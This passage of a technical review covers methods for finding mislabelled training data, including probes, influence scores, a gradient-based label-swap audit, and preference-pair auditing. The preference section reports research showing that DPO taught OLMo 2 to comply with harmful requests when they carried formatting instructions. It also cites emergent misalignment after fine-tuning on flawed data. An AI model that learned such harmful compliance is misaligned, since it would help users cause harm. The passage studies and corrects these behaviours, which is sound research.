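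Xiao and Wilson use "label detection" to mean recognising a text's class, not finding wrong labels. Their autoencoders were also tiny, with 1,024 latents trained on 2,400 texts, so larger ones might do better. Still, their result undermines the idea that training an autoencoder automatically gives cleaner single features than the hidden state already has. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly reports that autoencoders with their encoder or decoder frozen at random values came within 3% to 8% of fully trained ones when a probe could use five latents.

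The best recent result in favour of sparse features comes from detecting machine-written text. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a classifier using only latents whose automatic descriptions predicted their activity well. They compared it with a fine-tuned language model on one familiar and two unfamiliar collections of text:

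| Test texts | Fine-tuned model, AUC | Readable latents, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| COLING development set (familiar) | 0.998 | 0.969 |
| COLING test set (unfamiliar) | 0.856 | 0.953 |
| RAID (unfamiliar) | 0.936 | 0.945 |

Readable latents gave somewhat lower accuracy on familiar text but did better on unfamiliar text. The comparison changes two things at once, because the latents also came from a language model that hadn't been fine-tuned on the task. When Dugan and colleagues took latents from the fine-tuned model instead, the AUC on the COLING test set was only 0.824. Their main comparison doesn't include a logistic regression on the original model's hidden states, so the gain may come from using the original model rather than from the autoencoder. Consistent with this, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that linear probes were better than autoencoders at spotting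 harmful requests in unfamiliar data, and their team made research on autoencoders a lower priority.

### Surface cues and typing errors

Linear probes are strong competitors, but they can make correct predictions for the wrong reasons. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), two probes scored below a simple length-based rule in all 20 runs of one evaluation. The probes were trained on stored labels that marked some correct answers as wrong, partly because the grading program couldn't parse those answers.

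Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) designed the training data in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* to remove such shortcuts. Their probes predict whether a model's answer to a trivia question is correct. The researchers added "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probes to recognise whether the added word was right. The training data contained correct and incorrect answers with each word in equal numbers, so an answer's length or style gave no clue to whether the added word was right.

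In five of six tests on unfamiliar questions, these probes did better than ordinary probes for correct and incorrect answers. With one model, the AUC on a second set of questions was 0.74, compared with 0.65 for the ordinary probes. The ordinary probes did better on the original kind of question with two of the three models, as expected if they relied on cues specific to that dataset. The two kinds of probe also read different tokens, so the balanced labels may not explain the whole difference. A company could try the same design on its own data by following each message once with its given label and once with the other label.

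Small changes in wording can also mislead a probe. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that probes for true and false statements depend on how closely a statement resembles text familiar to the model. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) tested how ordinary typing errors affect a probe that screens messages for harmful requests. With about three small errors in each message, the AUC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925. But at a cut-off that flags 1% of harmless messages, the share of harmful ones caught dropped from 97.4% to 85.4%.

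The probe read a single hidden state at the end of each message. A typing error rotated the hidden state at that position by about 50 degrees, and most of the effect faded within ten tokens, so errors near the end affected the probe most. Averaging the last 16 hidden states cut the loss at the 1% cut-off from 12 points to less than one, though the loss was still 4.5 points when there were errors throughout the message. In a label check, a typing error in the last word could push a correctly labelled message up the list of suspected label errors, and the AUC might barely change.

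### What readable features are worth

Peng and colleagues accept that autoencoders tend to do worse than simple methods when the concept is known in advance, but argue that they are good at finding concepts nobody thought to look for. Checking whether a message is a complaint involves a known concept, because the company has already defined the class. Working out why certain labels keep going wrong means looking for unknown ones. The wrong labels might involve sarcasm, reference numbers or messages in German, and nobody could train a probe for each cause without first suspecting it.

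The CoLA and ChatGPT audits are examples of this kind of discovery, and in both, logistic regression found the same problems as the autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues still see two advantages in using autoencoders. Autoencoder latents can separate several independent patterns, whereas a probe finds one overall direction, and public collections of latents with descriptions already exist.

Logistic regression on held-out folds is the better way for the company to rank the 10,000 messages, since adding sparse features hasn't produced a consistent gain in accuracy. The company could then use latents to group the 1,000 flagged messages, so that a reviewer who finds one mislabelled message about a late refund sees similar ones next. Neither the CoLA audit nor the SAEfarer pilot measured whether reviewers find more wrong labels this way than by reading the same messages from most to least suspicious.

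## Gradients and influence scores

A probe predicts a label from the text alone, and the detector compares that prediction with the label in the data. A gradient already depends on the label, which is why the refund message's wrong label made its gradient much larger in the toy classifier. Researchers use gradients to estimate an example's *influence*, which is how much the model changed from training on it.

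### Training without one example

The direct way to measure influence is to train the model twice, with and without the refund message, and compare the two models' losses on some other message. Doing this for every message would take 10,000 extra training runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics:

increase in loss on z′ without z ≈ (1/n) × g(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

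Here z is the training example, z′ is the other example, n is the number of training examples, and g is the gradient of an example's loss at the finished weights. H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It accounts for the rest of the data. If moving the weights in some direction would sharply raise the loss on many other examples, removing z moves the weights little in that direction.

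*Self-influence* is the case where z and z′ are the same example. It estimates how much an example's loss would rise if the model had never trained on it. A mislabelled example tends to have high self-influence because little else in the data supports its label. Without the mislabelled refund message, the other refund messages would lead the model to predict "complaint", and the loss on "not a complaint" would be high. Removing a correctly labelled refund message would raise its loss much less, because many similar messages would remain.

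Koh and Liang tested this on 4,147 emails marked as spam or not spam. They flipped 10% of the labels, then trained a logistic regression on the words in each email. Checking emails in order of self-influence found the flipped labels faster than checking them in order of loss or at random. Logistic regression suits the formula, which assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Neural networks rarely meet either condition. Predicted and actual changes in loss still had a correlation of 0.86 in an image network that met neither, but the network had only 2,616 weights.

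BERT has about 100 million weights, so its Hessian has 10¹⁶ entries. Koh and Liang avoid building the matrix by estimating the product H⁻¹g(z′), which they need only once for each z′. Self-influence requires a separate product for every training example, because each example serves as its own z′, so most of the saving in computation is lost.

The formula also gives zero influence to any example the model fits perfectly, because the example's gradient is zero (Yang, Gu and Sun, 2025, *Integrated Influence*). A memorised wrong label therefore gets close to zero influence, even though the model may predict that label only because it trained on the example.

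### Adding up the training steps

*TracIn*, from Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, follows the actual training run instead of imagining a different dataset. If a training step uses only z, it moves the weights by −η × g(z), where η is the step size. The loss on z′ then falls by about η × g(z)·g(z′). Adding up these amounts over every step that used z gives its influence on z′. Developers rarely save the model after every step, so the practical version uses a few checkpoints, numbered k:

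TracIn(z, z′) = Σ η_k × g_k(z)·g_k(z′)

self-influence(z) = Σ η_k × ‖g_k(z)‖²

In TracIn, an example's self-influence is the squared length of its gradient, summed over the checkpoints. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that TracIn's theory assumes plain gradient descent on one example at a time, which is unrealistic.

For a two-class classifier head, the squared length has a simple form, where p is the probability of the given label and h is the hidden state:

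‖g‖² = 2 × (1 − p)² × ‖h‖²

The toy hidden state has ‖h‖² = 5.25. The model gives the wrong label a probability of 0.047, so its squared gradient norm is 9.5. The correct label has a probability of 0.953 and a squared gradient norm of 0.024, about 400 times smaller. Once the model has memorised the wrong label and gives it a probability of 0.98, the squared gradient norm falls to 0.004, the same as for a correct label with that probability. The gradient norm at the final checkpoint therefore no longer distinguishes the two, but TracIn's sum over checkpoints still includes the large early values. For this reason, Pruthi and colleagues recommend using checkpoints from the period when the loss is falling steadily.

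In this formula, self-influence depends on p, as loss does, and only the length of the hidden state can make their rankings differ. Self-influence therefore has the same weakness as loss with systematic errors. Among the complaints phrased as questions, the 50 correct labels would have (0.9/0.1)² = 81 times the self-influence of the 450 wrong ones, if the hidden states are equally long. Correct but unusual examples can also score high. According to *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024), influence estimates are too high for outliers with very large gradients, and the company's German message could be such an outlier.

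Pruthi and colleagues tested TracIn on 50,000 small photographs after changing 10% of the labels, each to the wrong category to which a trained model gave the highest probability. The 20% of photographs with the highest self-influence contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, so slightly more than 40% of the labels in that group were wrong. The top 20% ranked by influence functions contained less than 50% of the wrong labels. Scores from an early checkpoint placed more mislabelled deer and frogs near the top, while scores from a later one placed more mislabelled trucks there.

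### Models with billions of weights

A gradient has one number per weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, that is 32 gigabytes per example at four bytes a number. Self-influence needs only the gradient's length, so a program can compute the length and discard the gradient. Comparing many examples with each other requires storing their gradients, so researchers usually keep the gradients for only a few layers or compress them.

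Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared methods of this kind on language models in *DATE-LM*. Their benchmark didn't include label errors, but one task was similar. They mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary conversations, and each method ranked every example by its relation to a separate set of known unsafe ones. In a harder version, the ordinary data also contained safe refusals of toxic requests, which look like unsafe examples. The table gives areas under the precision-recall curve. WildGuard is a ready-made safety classifier, and the other methods used an 8-billion-weight Llama model.

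| Method | Ordinary conversations | With safe refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Cosine similarity of hidden states | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Dot product of gradients | 0.371 | 0.234 |

Comparing hidden states took less computation than comparing gradients and was more accurate. Both methods made mistakes on the refusals, much as label error detectors do on hard examples with correct labels. The results were closer with two smaller models, and on one of them a gradient method called LESS was slightly better than hidden states. Gradients were more useful for tracing a fact a model had learned back to the training text it came from, though with the 8-billion-weight model they were barely better than hidden states. Jiao and colleagues conclude that no method is best at every task.

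In a test of choosing fine-tuning data for another 8-billion-weight model, comparing gradients took 11 times as much computation as choosing at random, and comparing hidden states took 6 times as much. Two methods that approximate the influence function, DataInf and EKFAC, didn't scale to models of this size.

Cosine similarity was consistently better than the dot product, which suggests that a gradient's direction is a more reliable signal than its size.

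### The label-swap audit

Li and colleagues developed a detector that ignores the size of the gradient altogether. It needs the finished model and its labelled training data, but no checkpoints, correct labels or further training. It works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of an example's loss under its given label. Use only the weights that produce the attention and feed-forward updates in the last four layers, about 11.8 million of them in RoBERTa.
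2. Remove the signs and divide by the total, so that the numbers add up to 1. The result is the example's *allocation*:

   allocation = |g| / sum of |g|

3. Average the allocations of all examples with the same label to get a class mean.
4. Calculate the same margin as for hidden states (similarity to the mean of the labelled class minus the highest similarity to any other class mean), using allocations instead.

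5. Relabel the example as the most similar other class, then repeat steps 1, 2 and 4 with the new label.
6. Flag the example if the new margin is higher than the old one. The new label is the suggested correction.

A gradient of (0.03, −0.01, 0, 0.06) becomes the allocation (0.3, 0.1, 0, 0.6), and so does a gradient a hundred times smaller. Suppose the company's classes were "complaint", "question" and "praise", and the refund message were labelled "question". Its allocation might have a cosine similarity of 0.81 with the "question" mean and 0.84 with the "complaint" mean, for a margin of −0.03. If the message were relabelled "complaint", its new allocation might have a similarity of 0.93 with the "complaint" mean and at most 0.80 with the others, for a margin of 0.13. The audit would flag the message and suggest "complaint".

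### Why a memorised label still leaves a trace

Li and colleagues give a short proof that the model's confidence in a label has no direct effect on the allocation. Let f_c be the logit of class c and ∇f_c its gradient. The gradient of the loss under label y is

∇loss = Σ (p_c − t_c) ∇f_c

where t_c is 1 for class y and 0 for the others. The term for class y is −(1 − p_y)∇f_y. The other probabilities add up to 1 − p_y, so each one equals (1 − p_y) × r_c, where r_c is that class's share of the remaining probability. The factor (1 − p_y) is now in every term:

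∇loss = −(1 − p_y) × (∇f_y − Σ r_c ∇f_c), with the sum over the other classes

Removing the signs and dividing by the total cancels the factor:

allocation = |∇f_y − Σ r_c ∇f_c| / sum of |∇f_y − Σ r_c ∇f_c|

When memorisation raises p_y from 0.02 to 0.98, the factor 1 − p_y drops from 0.98 to 0.02. Loss, gradient length and self-influence all shrink with it, but the allocation doesn't.

Training changes the weights and therefore the logits' gradients, so the proof doesn't show that the rest of the formula stays the same. Only experiments can show how much of the pattern remains. In Li and colleagues' image experiments, allocations computed from the classifier head alone gave an average AUC of 0.957 after two epochs and 0.654 after the model had memorised its labels. Allocations computed from the last four layers still gave 0.958 at the end of training. Li and colleagues conclude that memorisation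 changes the final features more than the signals in earlier layers.

The pattern reflects both an example's content and its label, because the gradient of a layer's weights combines the layer's input with an error signal sent back from the output. The input reflects the content, and the error signal depends on the label. If an example of a cat is labelled "dog", its pattern combines a cat's content with a dog's error signal and resembles neither class. Relabelling it "cat" makes the content and error signal match.

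Both parts of step 2 matter. On a ten-category image dataset where 40% of the crowd workers' labels were wrong, the audit's AUC was 0.965. It fell to 0.784 without the division by the total, and to 0.765 with the signs left in.

### Results on images and text

The table shows average AUCs. Every score is computed at the end of training, except TracIn, which also uses earlier checkpoints. The image tests combined two pre-trained models with eleven sets of labels, each with 5% to 60% of its labels wrong. Some errors came from crowd workers or the web, and others were added at random. The nine text settings are those with 37% to 40% of labels wrong.

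| Score | 22 image settings | 9 text settings |
|---|---|---|
| Label-swap audit | 0.949 | 0.723 |
| Margin to class means of hidden states | 0.888 | 0.578 |
| Loss | 0.838 | 0.564 |
| Gradient length | 0.830 | 0.557 |
| Self-influence | 0.827 | 0.556 |
| Neighbour vote | 0.733 | 0.534 |
| TracIn | 0.935 | 0.760 |

In all 31 settings, the audit was the best of the scores that use only the final model. TracIn did better than the audit in seven of the nine text settings, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Text results also varied a lot with the random seed used in training. With RoBERTa on pairs of questions, the audit's AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.84.

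Anyone who can save an early checkpoint can more easily use its loss instead. On the photographs with 40% wrong labels, the plain loss after two epochs did slightly better than the audit at the end of training. The audit is most useful to someone who receives a finished model and its training data.

Li and colleagues compare the audit with confident learning only on images. Over eleven settings, confident learning had a slightly higher AUC (0.969 against 0.958), but a smaller share of the labels it flagged were wrong (85% against 94%). The audit was clearly better on the 100-category dataset where 40% of each category's labels had been changed to one similar category. Its AUC there was 0.935, against 0.709 for TracIn and 0.69 for confident learning.

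The audit took 14 to 27 seconds for 5,000 images on one graphics processor, while confident learning took about 23 minutes for its extra models. For 5,000 texts, the audit took 30 seconds with RoBERTa and 16 minutes with Qwen3, a language model with 1.7 billion weights. The time grows in proportion to the number of examples, so the company could audit its 10,000 messages with RoBERTa in about a minute.

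The company also wouldn't have to show the messages to an outside auditor. The auditor needs only 2K + 4 numbers per example for K classes, plus two numbers for each class, and the company can compute these itself. With two classes, that is eight numbers per message. Li and colleagues trained a network to rebuild photographs from such numbers, and the results were no closer to the originals than the average image of the category. They didn't try this attack on text.

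Removing the flagged images and retraining raised test accuracy in all 22 image settings, by 11.5 points on average, while removing the same number at random changed it by less than 2 points either way. The average is high because many settings had very noisy labels. In one setting with 60% of labels wrong, accuracy rose from 48.1% to 94.7%, but with 5% wrong it rose only from 96.6% to 97.0%. On eleven of the settings, average accuracy after retraining was 90.2% with the audit, 90.3% with confident learning, and 85.8% with removal of the highest-loss images.

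### Estimating how many labels are wrong

The share of examples that a detector flags is also a rough estimate of the error rate. Suppose a dataset has N examples and a share ρ of its labels are wrong. The number of wrong labels that the detector flags is N × ρ × recall. It is also the number of flagged examples times precision. Setting the two equal and dividing by N gives

share flagged = ρ × recall / precision

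The detector flags a smaller share of the data than the true error rate whenever its recall is lower than its precision, as is usually the case for the audit. For example, if 10% of the labels are wrong, recall is 0.6 and precision is 0.95, it flags 10% × 0.6 / 0.95 = 6.3% of the data. On ten-category photographs with memorised labels, using one of the two image models, the number of examples the audit flagged was between 54% and 96% of the number of wrong labels.

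The share flagged can be higher than the true error rate. On datasets with no known errors, the audit still flagged up to 1.0% of the images. On photographs of 1,000 species with 40% of labels wrong at random, it flagged 42.5%, because recall (0.974) was higher than precision (0.916). The company can get a safer figure by checking the flagged messages and counting only the real errors, which equals the share flagged times precision. In the example above, that is 6.3% × 0.95 = 6.0%, and the true rate can't be lower.

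The bound can also be too loose to be useful. In most text settings, the audit flagged only 1% to 12% of the examples when about 40% were mislabelled. RoBERTa on question pairs was the exception, averaging 25%, because three of the five models hadn't memorised their wrong labels. In one of those three runs, the audit flagged 46.7%, more than the true 38.8%.

### Errors between similar classes

The audit misses many errors that confuse similar classes. In a 100-category image dataset, it found 28% of the crowd workers' errors between related categories, such as two kinds of tree, and 54% of their other errors. On the species photographs, it found 97% of the labels the researchers had changed to a random species but only 49% of those changed to a related one.

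An oak with the label "maple" shares most of its features with maples, so its allocation is close to both class means and relabelling it changes the margin very little. The audit therefore counts mostly obvious label errors. On photographs labelled by one randomly chosen person, 5.2% of labels were wrong, and the audit found 24% of these errors with one image model and 16% with the other. Most of the errors were on photographs that people often disagreed about, so some may be closer to label variation than to clear mistakes.

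The audit could also miss systematic errors. Li and colleagues argue that a wrongly labelled example stands out because it lacks the features its labelled class shares. But mislabelled complaints phrased as questions share that phrasing, which the model can use to learn the wrong label for all of them.

### Why text is harder

The signal is present in text early in training. After one epoch on the three tasks with randomly changed labels, the audit flagged 40% to 47% of the examples, compared with the 39% to 40% that were mislabelled. Most of the signal disappeared as the models memorised the labels.

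One cause is probably the number of classes. With only two, the formula for the allocation reduces to |∇f_y − ∇f_other| divided by its total. Swapping the label only reverses the sign inside the bars, so the allocation is the same under both labels. The relabelling step therefore adds almost nothing, and only the example's content can reveal the error. The audit's AUC averaged 0.68 in the four text settings with two classes and 0.76 in the five with three or four. The company's own task has two classes.

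The high error rate also matters more with two classes. If 40% of labels are wrong, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by only 60 to 40 with two classes, whereas with three classes and random errors the correct label leads each wrong one by 60 to 20. The smaller lead may explain TracIn's weak results. TracIn averaged 0.67 on two-class text and 0.71 on the images where 40% of each category's labels had moved to one similar category, which is also a 60 to 40 split. The smaller lead doesn't explain the audit's results, because the audit scored 0.935 on those images.

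The content of the classes may also matter. Photographs of trucks have wheels and windscreens in common, but pairs of sentences that contradict each other can be about anything, so the average allocation of a class of such pairs may not be very distinctive. Li and colleagues ran no experiment that separates these explanations.

None of the nine text settings had an error rate close to the company's 5%. In the best setting, DeBERTa on sentence pairs, the audit found 29% of the wrong labels and flagged 0.7% of the correct ones. At those rates, it would flag about 147 wrong labels and 70 correct ones in the company's 10,000 messages. In the worst setting, RoBERTa on news topics, it found 2% of the wrong labels, which would mean flagging about 10 wrong labels and 10 correct ones for the company. A model trained on data with fewer errors might give better or worse results than either.

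## Wrong labels in preference data

In the examples so far, each label assigned a class to one text. Chat models also learn from labels that mark the better of two answers to a prompt. The prompt with its accepted and rejected answers is a *preference pair*, and the pair is mislabelled if the rejected answer is better according to the annotator's instructions.

Suppose the company builds a chatbot and asks annotators to prefer the reply that does more to solve the customer's problem. For the refund message, one reply is "Sorry about the wait. I've sent your refund today" and the other is "Refunds usually take ten days." An annotator who prefers the second reply mislabels the pair. That reply is polite and accurate, and it would be the right choice over one that ignored the question, so a reviewer has to read the prompt and both replies to see the error.

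A common way to train on such pairs is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). If π(A) and π(R) are the probabilities that the model gives the accepted and rejected answers, and π₀ stands for the same probabilities before this training, then

u = β × [log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(R)/π₀(R))]

loss = −log(1 / (1 + e^−u))

where β is a constant that the developers choose. The loss falls as the accepted answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Swapping the answers reverses the sign of u. Before the first step u is 0 for every pair, so the gradient of a reversed pair is exactly the opposite of the gradient of the correct one.

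Reversed pairs can be hard to notice in the trained model. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports an experiment on *reward models*, which learn from pairs to score any answer, with up to half of the pairs in a public dataset reversed at random. The average gap between the scores of accepted and rejected answers halved only when 16% of the pairs were reversed for one model, and 33% for another. With half of the pairs reversed, the labels carried no information, and the scores mostly followed the length of the answer. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead assumes that the chance of a reversal depends on the content of the pair, as in example-dependent noise.

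### A model that stopped refusing

Ai2, a non-profit research institute, publishes the training data and intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo 2 language models, so outsiders can compare a model just before and just after DPO. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri did this with the 7-billion-weight model in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

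They found that DPO had taught the model to comply with some harmful requests if the prompt also said how to format the answer. Both checkpoints always refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the prompt added a 50-word limit, the earlier checkpoint still refused, but the later one complied 95% of the time. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-weight model.

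To trace the behaviour to particular pairs, the researchers built a detector from hidden states:

1. Grok 4, another language model, wrote 8,000 harmful requests. Both OLMo checkpoints answered each request 100 times with formatting instructions and 100 times without, and GPT-5-mini scored the answers for toxicity.
2. The researchers kept the 150 requests on which only the later checkpoint, and only with the formatting instructions, gave harmful answers.
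3. They ran both checkpoints' answers to these requests through the earlier checkpoint and averaged each answer's hidden states at layer 20. Subtracting the earlier checkpoint's answer from the later one's, then averaging over the 150 requests, gave a *behaviour vector*.
4. For each of the 378,000 training pairs, they computed a *pair vector* in the same way, as the average for the accepted answer minus the average for the rejected one.
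5. They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between their pair vector and the behaviour vector.

Suppose each hidden state has three numbers and the behaviour vector is (0.6, 0.8, 0). If the accepted answer's hidden states average (1.3, −0.6, 1.2) and the rejected answer's average (1.0, −1.0, 0.5), the pair vector is the difference, (0.3, 0.4, 0.7), and its cosine similarity with the behaviour vector is 0.58. Reversing the label would change the similarity to −0.58. A pair vector therefore depends on the label, unlike the hidden state of a single text. The hidden states come from a checkpoint that hadn't yet trained on the pairs, so the model can't have memorised their labels.

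As a check, the researchers added the behaviour vector to the earlier checkpoint's hidden states. The checkpoint began to comply with harmful requests, but again only when the requests came with formatting instructions.

In the five highest-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with a crude, explicit or mocking request and the rejected answer refused. In the five lowest-ranked pairs, the accepted answer refused and the rejected one complied.

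### Removing and swapping the pairs

Goodfire then edited the dataset, repeated DPO from the earlier checkpoint and measured harmful answers to 120 real user prompts of the same form.

| Change to the training data | Fall in harmful answers | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Swap the answers in those pairs | 78% | The same, and a small drop in mathematics |
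| Remove every pair with an answer from four source models | 84% | No significant drop in mathematics |

The main text reports that filtering did not harm the model's handling of harmless requests, but the appendix reports the slight increase in refusals shown here.

The change in the last row of the table was possible because Ai2 had collected the answers from 20 language models. The researchers calculated what share of each model's accepted answers were among the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs, then removed the four models with the highest shares. This is less targeted than removing 30,000 pairs, and would discard about 37% of the dataset if all 20 models had contributed equally. The researchers tried four ways of ranking the pairs, and each gave a different set of four models.

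They also compared their ranking with two other methods. In the first, GPT-5-mini rated the toxicity of both answers, and the researchers ranked pairs by the difference. The second was LESS, the gradient method in Jiao and colleagues' benchmark, which the researchers adapted to DPO. The behaviour vector worked best when they removed or swapped 30,000 pairs. But when they removed the smallest number of pairs they tested, both other methods reduced the behaviour more. A team that can edit only a few pairs might therefore do better with one of those methods.

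Ranking the full dataset cost about $30 with the behaviour vector, $320 with the gradient method and $500 with GPT-5-mini. These figures leave out the cost of building the vector, which involved generating and scoring 3.2 million answers in steps 1 and 2, over four times the 756,000 that GPT-5-mini has to score in the training data. The gradient method shares this cost because it used the same 150 requests, but the toxicity ranking doesn't need those requests. The behaviour vector is cheap mainly for someone who already has one and wants to check more data.

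### Checking data before training

The method extends *persona vectors*, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is built from a description of a trait, such as "evil" or "sycophantic", rather than from two checkpoints. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines it as the difference between the average hidden states of answers that show the trait and answers that don't.

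Chen and colleagues also used these vectors to screen training data. For each example, the model writes its own answer to the prompt, and the score is

projection difference = v · [a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)]

where v is the persona vector and a is an answer's average hidden state. A high score suggests that training on the example would move the model towards the trait. Goodfire put the rejected answer in the place of the model's own. Its version can trace a behaviour that nobody has described, but someone first has to train a model that shows the behaviour. A persona vector needs only the untrained model and a guess about what might go wrong.

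*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) connects this score to influence functions. The method estimates how a training example affects v · a, the strength of a trait in the model's hidden states, rather than the loss on another example. Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix and ignoring how the weights shape the two examples' hidden states leaves roughly the projection difference. Also dropping the model's own answer leaves v · a(training answer), which Kowal and colleagues call a vector filter. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, 142 with the projection difference and 57 with the vector filter.

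The shortcuts work less well when the flaws in the data don't resemble the trait being scored. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures of sound examples and flawed ones, such as bad medical advice or wrong solutions to maths problems. Such training can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. Kowal and colleagues then removed the examples with the highest scores for "evil" and trained again. Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. The shortcuts did well on medical advice but worse on the maths mistakes, which don't look evil, and there the vector filter sometimes failed completely.

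The vector filter did best on a real collection of conversations. Fine-tuning on all the conversations raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the filter ranked safest gave the same instruction score, 67, but an "evil" score of 0.8.

### Describing what the pairs reward

Behaviour vectors and persona vectors both need a target. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, look for patterns without one. They embed both answers with a separate text-embedding model, subtract one embedding from the other, and train a small sparse autoencoder on the differences, with 32 latents and about four active per pair. A language model describes each latent, and a logistic regression estimates how much each one affects which answer people choose, controlling for length.

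These few features predict people's choices with an average AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a fine-tuned reward model. They also show that preferences differ between datasets. On LMArena, where users vote between two chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered it by 14 points. Developers who mix the two datasets train a model on opposite preferences for similar pairs.

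Movva and colleagues then swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the 1,000 LMArena pairs with the strongest refusal feature. A reward model trained on the original votes picked the safe answer on only 8.9% of a benchmark's safety questions, where guessing would get 25%. Training on the swapped data raised this to 46.2% and barely changed accuracy on other questions.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, a later Goodfire paper, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to the hidden states of the model being trained. They used Dolci, the preference dataset for Ai2's newer OLMo 3, to predict which groups of sparse features DPO would strengthen or weaken. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in the changes they later measured (R² = 0.9). They also used the features to find pairs whose accepted answers comply with harmful requests, and Ai2 (2026) has published an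 account of these findings. In one example from Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the prompt sets up a fictional world without ethics and asks a "rogue AI" to find a drug dealer.

Removing the responsible pairs doesn't always remove the behaviour. Bhalla and colleagues filtered out one kind of questionable fan fiction, but DPO still made the model more willing to write it, possibly because related examples remained in the data. For refusing harmful requests, the most consistent method subtracted a score for the unwanted concept from the training reward and left the labels unchanged.

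### Were the labels wrong?

Goodfire interprets the success of swapping as a sign that the data contains "systematically mislabeled pairs", but whether that is right depends on the labelling rules. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the paper on these models, reports that GPT-4o rated every answer for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and following instructions. The answer with the highest average rating became the accepted one, and the rejected answer was picked at random from the rest. None of the four criteria concerns harm. An answer that writes the requested text within the word limit can reasonably beat a refusal on helpfulness and following instructions, so many of the 30,000 pairs may be labelled correctly under these rules.

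The labels are easier to call wrong if they are judged by what Ai2 wanted the model to do. The models' scores on Ai2's own safety tests fell during DPO, from 94.6 to 93.7 for the 7-billion-weight model and from 94.3 to 90.3 for the 13-billion-weight one. By that standard, the mistake is in the rating rules, and the fix is to add a criterion about harm and rate the answers again. LMArena's votes are descriptive annotation in Röttger and colleagues' sense, so a vote for a harmful answer can be accurate even if developers don't want a model to learn from it.

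The improvement after swapping doesn't show that the labels were wrong, because swapping would reduce the behaviour even if every label were correct. Removing a pair stops it from training the model to comply, and swapping it also trains the model to refuse. Someone who wanted a model that never refused could swap the pairs at the bottom of the ranking, see refusals fall, and conclude by the same logic that those labels were wrong.

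In one of the five lowest-ranked pairs, the accepted answer refuses a harmless request for a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme, so the label may well be wrong. The ranking places this pair among the least suspicious because it measures similarity to one behaviour, not whether the accepted answer is better. In one of the five highest-ranked pairs, the user asks for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and careful annotators could disagree about whether refusing is the better answer.

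Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, show more directly that an example can be wrong without doing much harm. They fine-tuned a model on only bad careers advice, and it then gave misaligned answers to about 45% of test questions. Removing the fifth of the examples with the highest influence scores lowered the rate to about 40%, while removing the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. In a mixture of good and bad advice, the safety classifier WildGuard identified the bad examples with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for the influence scores, but filtering by influence changed the model's behaviour at least as much as filtering with WildGuard.

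Ai2 or Goodfire could estimate how many of the 30,000 pairs are mislabelled by drawing a few hundred at random and hiding which answer was accepted. Reviewers would choose the better answer in each pair, using a written rule that covers harmful requests. The share of pairs on which they contradict the label would estimate the ranking's precision under that rule. A second group using the original four criteria would show how much of the disagreement comes from the change of rule.

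## Detecting examples outside the training distribution

The company's classifier will also receive new messages with no labels to check. Some will be unlike anything in its 10,000 training examples, and its predictions on those may be unreliable. An out-of-distribution detector scores how unfamiliar each message looks, using only the model's internal signals and some training data for comparison.

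### New topics and new styles

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) divides a text's features into semantic features, which are closely tied to its label, and background features, which aren't. A *semantic shift* introduces classes absent from training. A *background shift* changes the style or source of the texts but keeps the same classes. For example, film reviews on IMDB and book reviews on GoodReads share many words of praise, such as "beautifully", but differ in the words around them.

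Suppose the company's classes are "complaint", "question" and "praise":

| Message | What is new | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| "Wo finde ich meine Rechnung?" | Language | Question |
| "I'd like to apply for the warehouse job." | Topic | None |
| "Ich möchte mich als Fahrer bewerben." (an application to be a driver) | Both | None |

A classifier that handles German can label the first message correctly, so the company may prefer to improve the classifier rather than reject the message. No classifier with these three classes can label a job application correctly. With the company's usual two classes, the correct label would be "not a complaint", so whether a text counts as a semantic shift depends on the classes as well as the text.

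To test detectors, researchers usually take unfamiliar examples from another dataset or from classes left out of training. *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) uses reviews of products sold online as the unfamiliar examples for a model trained on film reviews, and 36 categories of news for a model trained on five others.

### Four common scores

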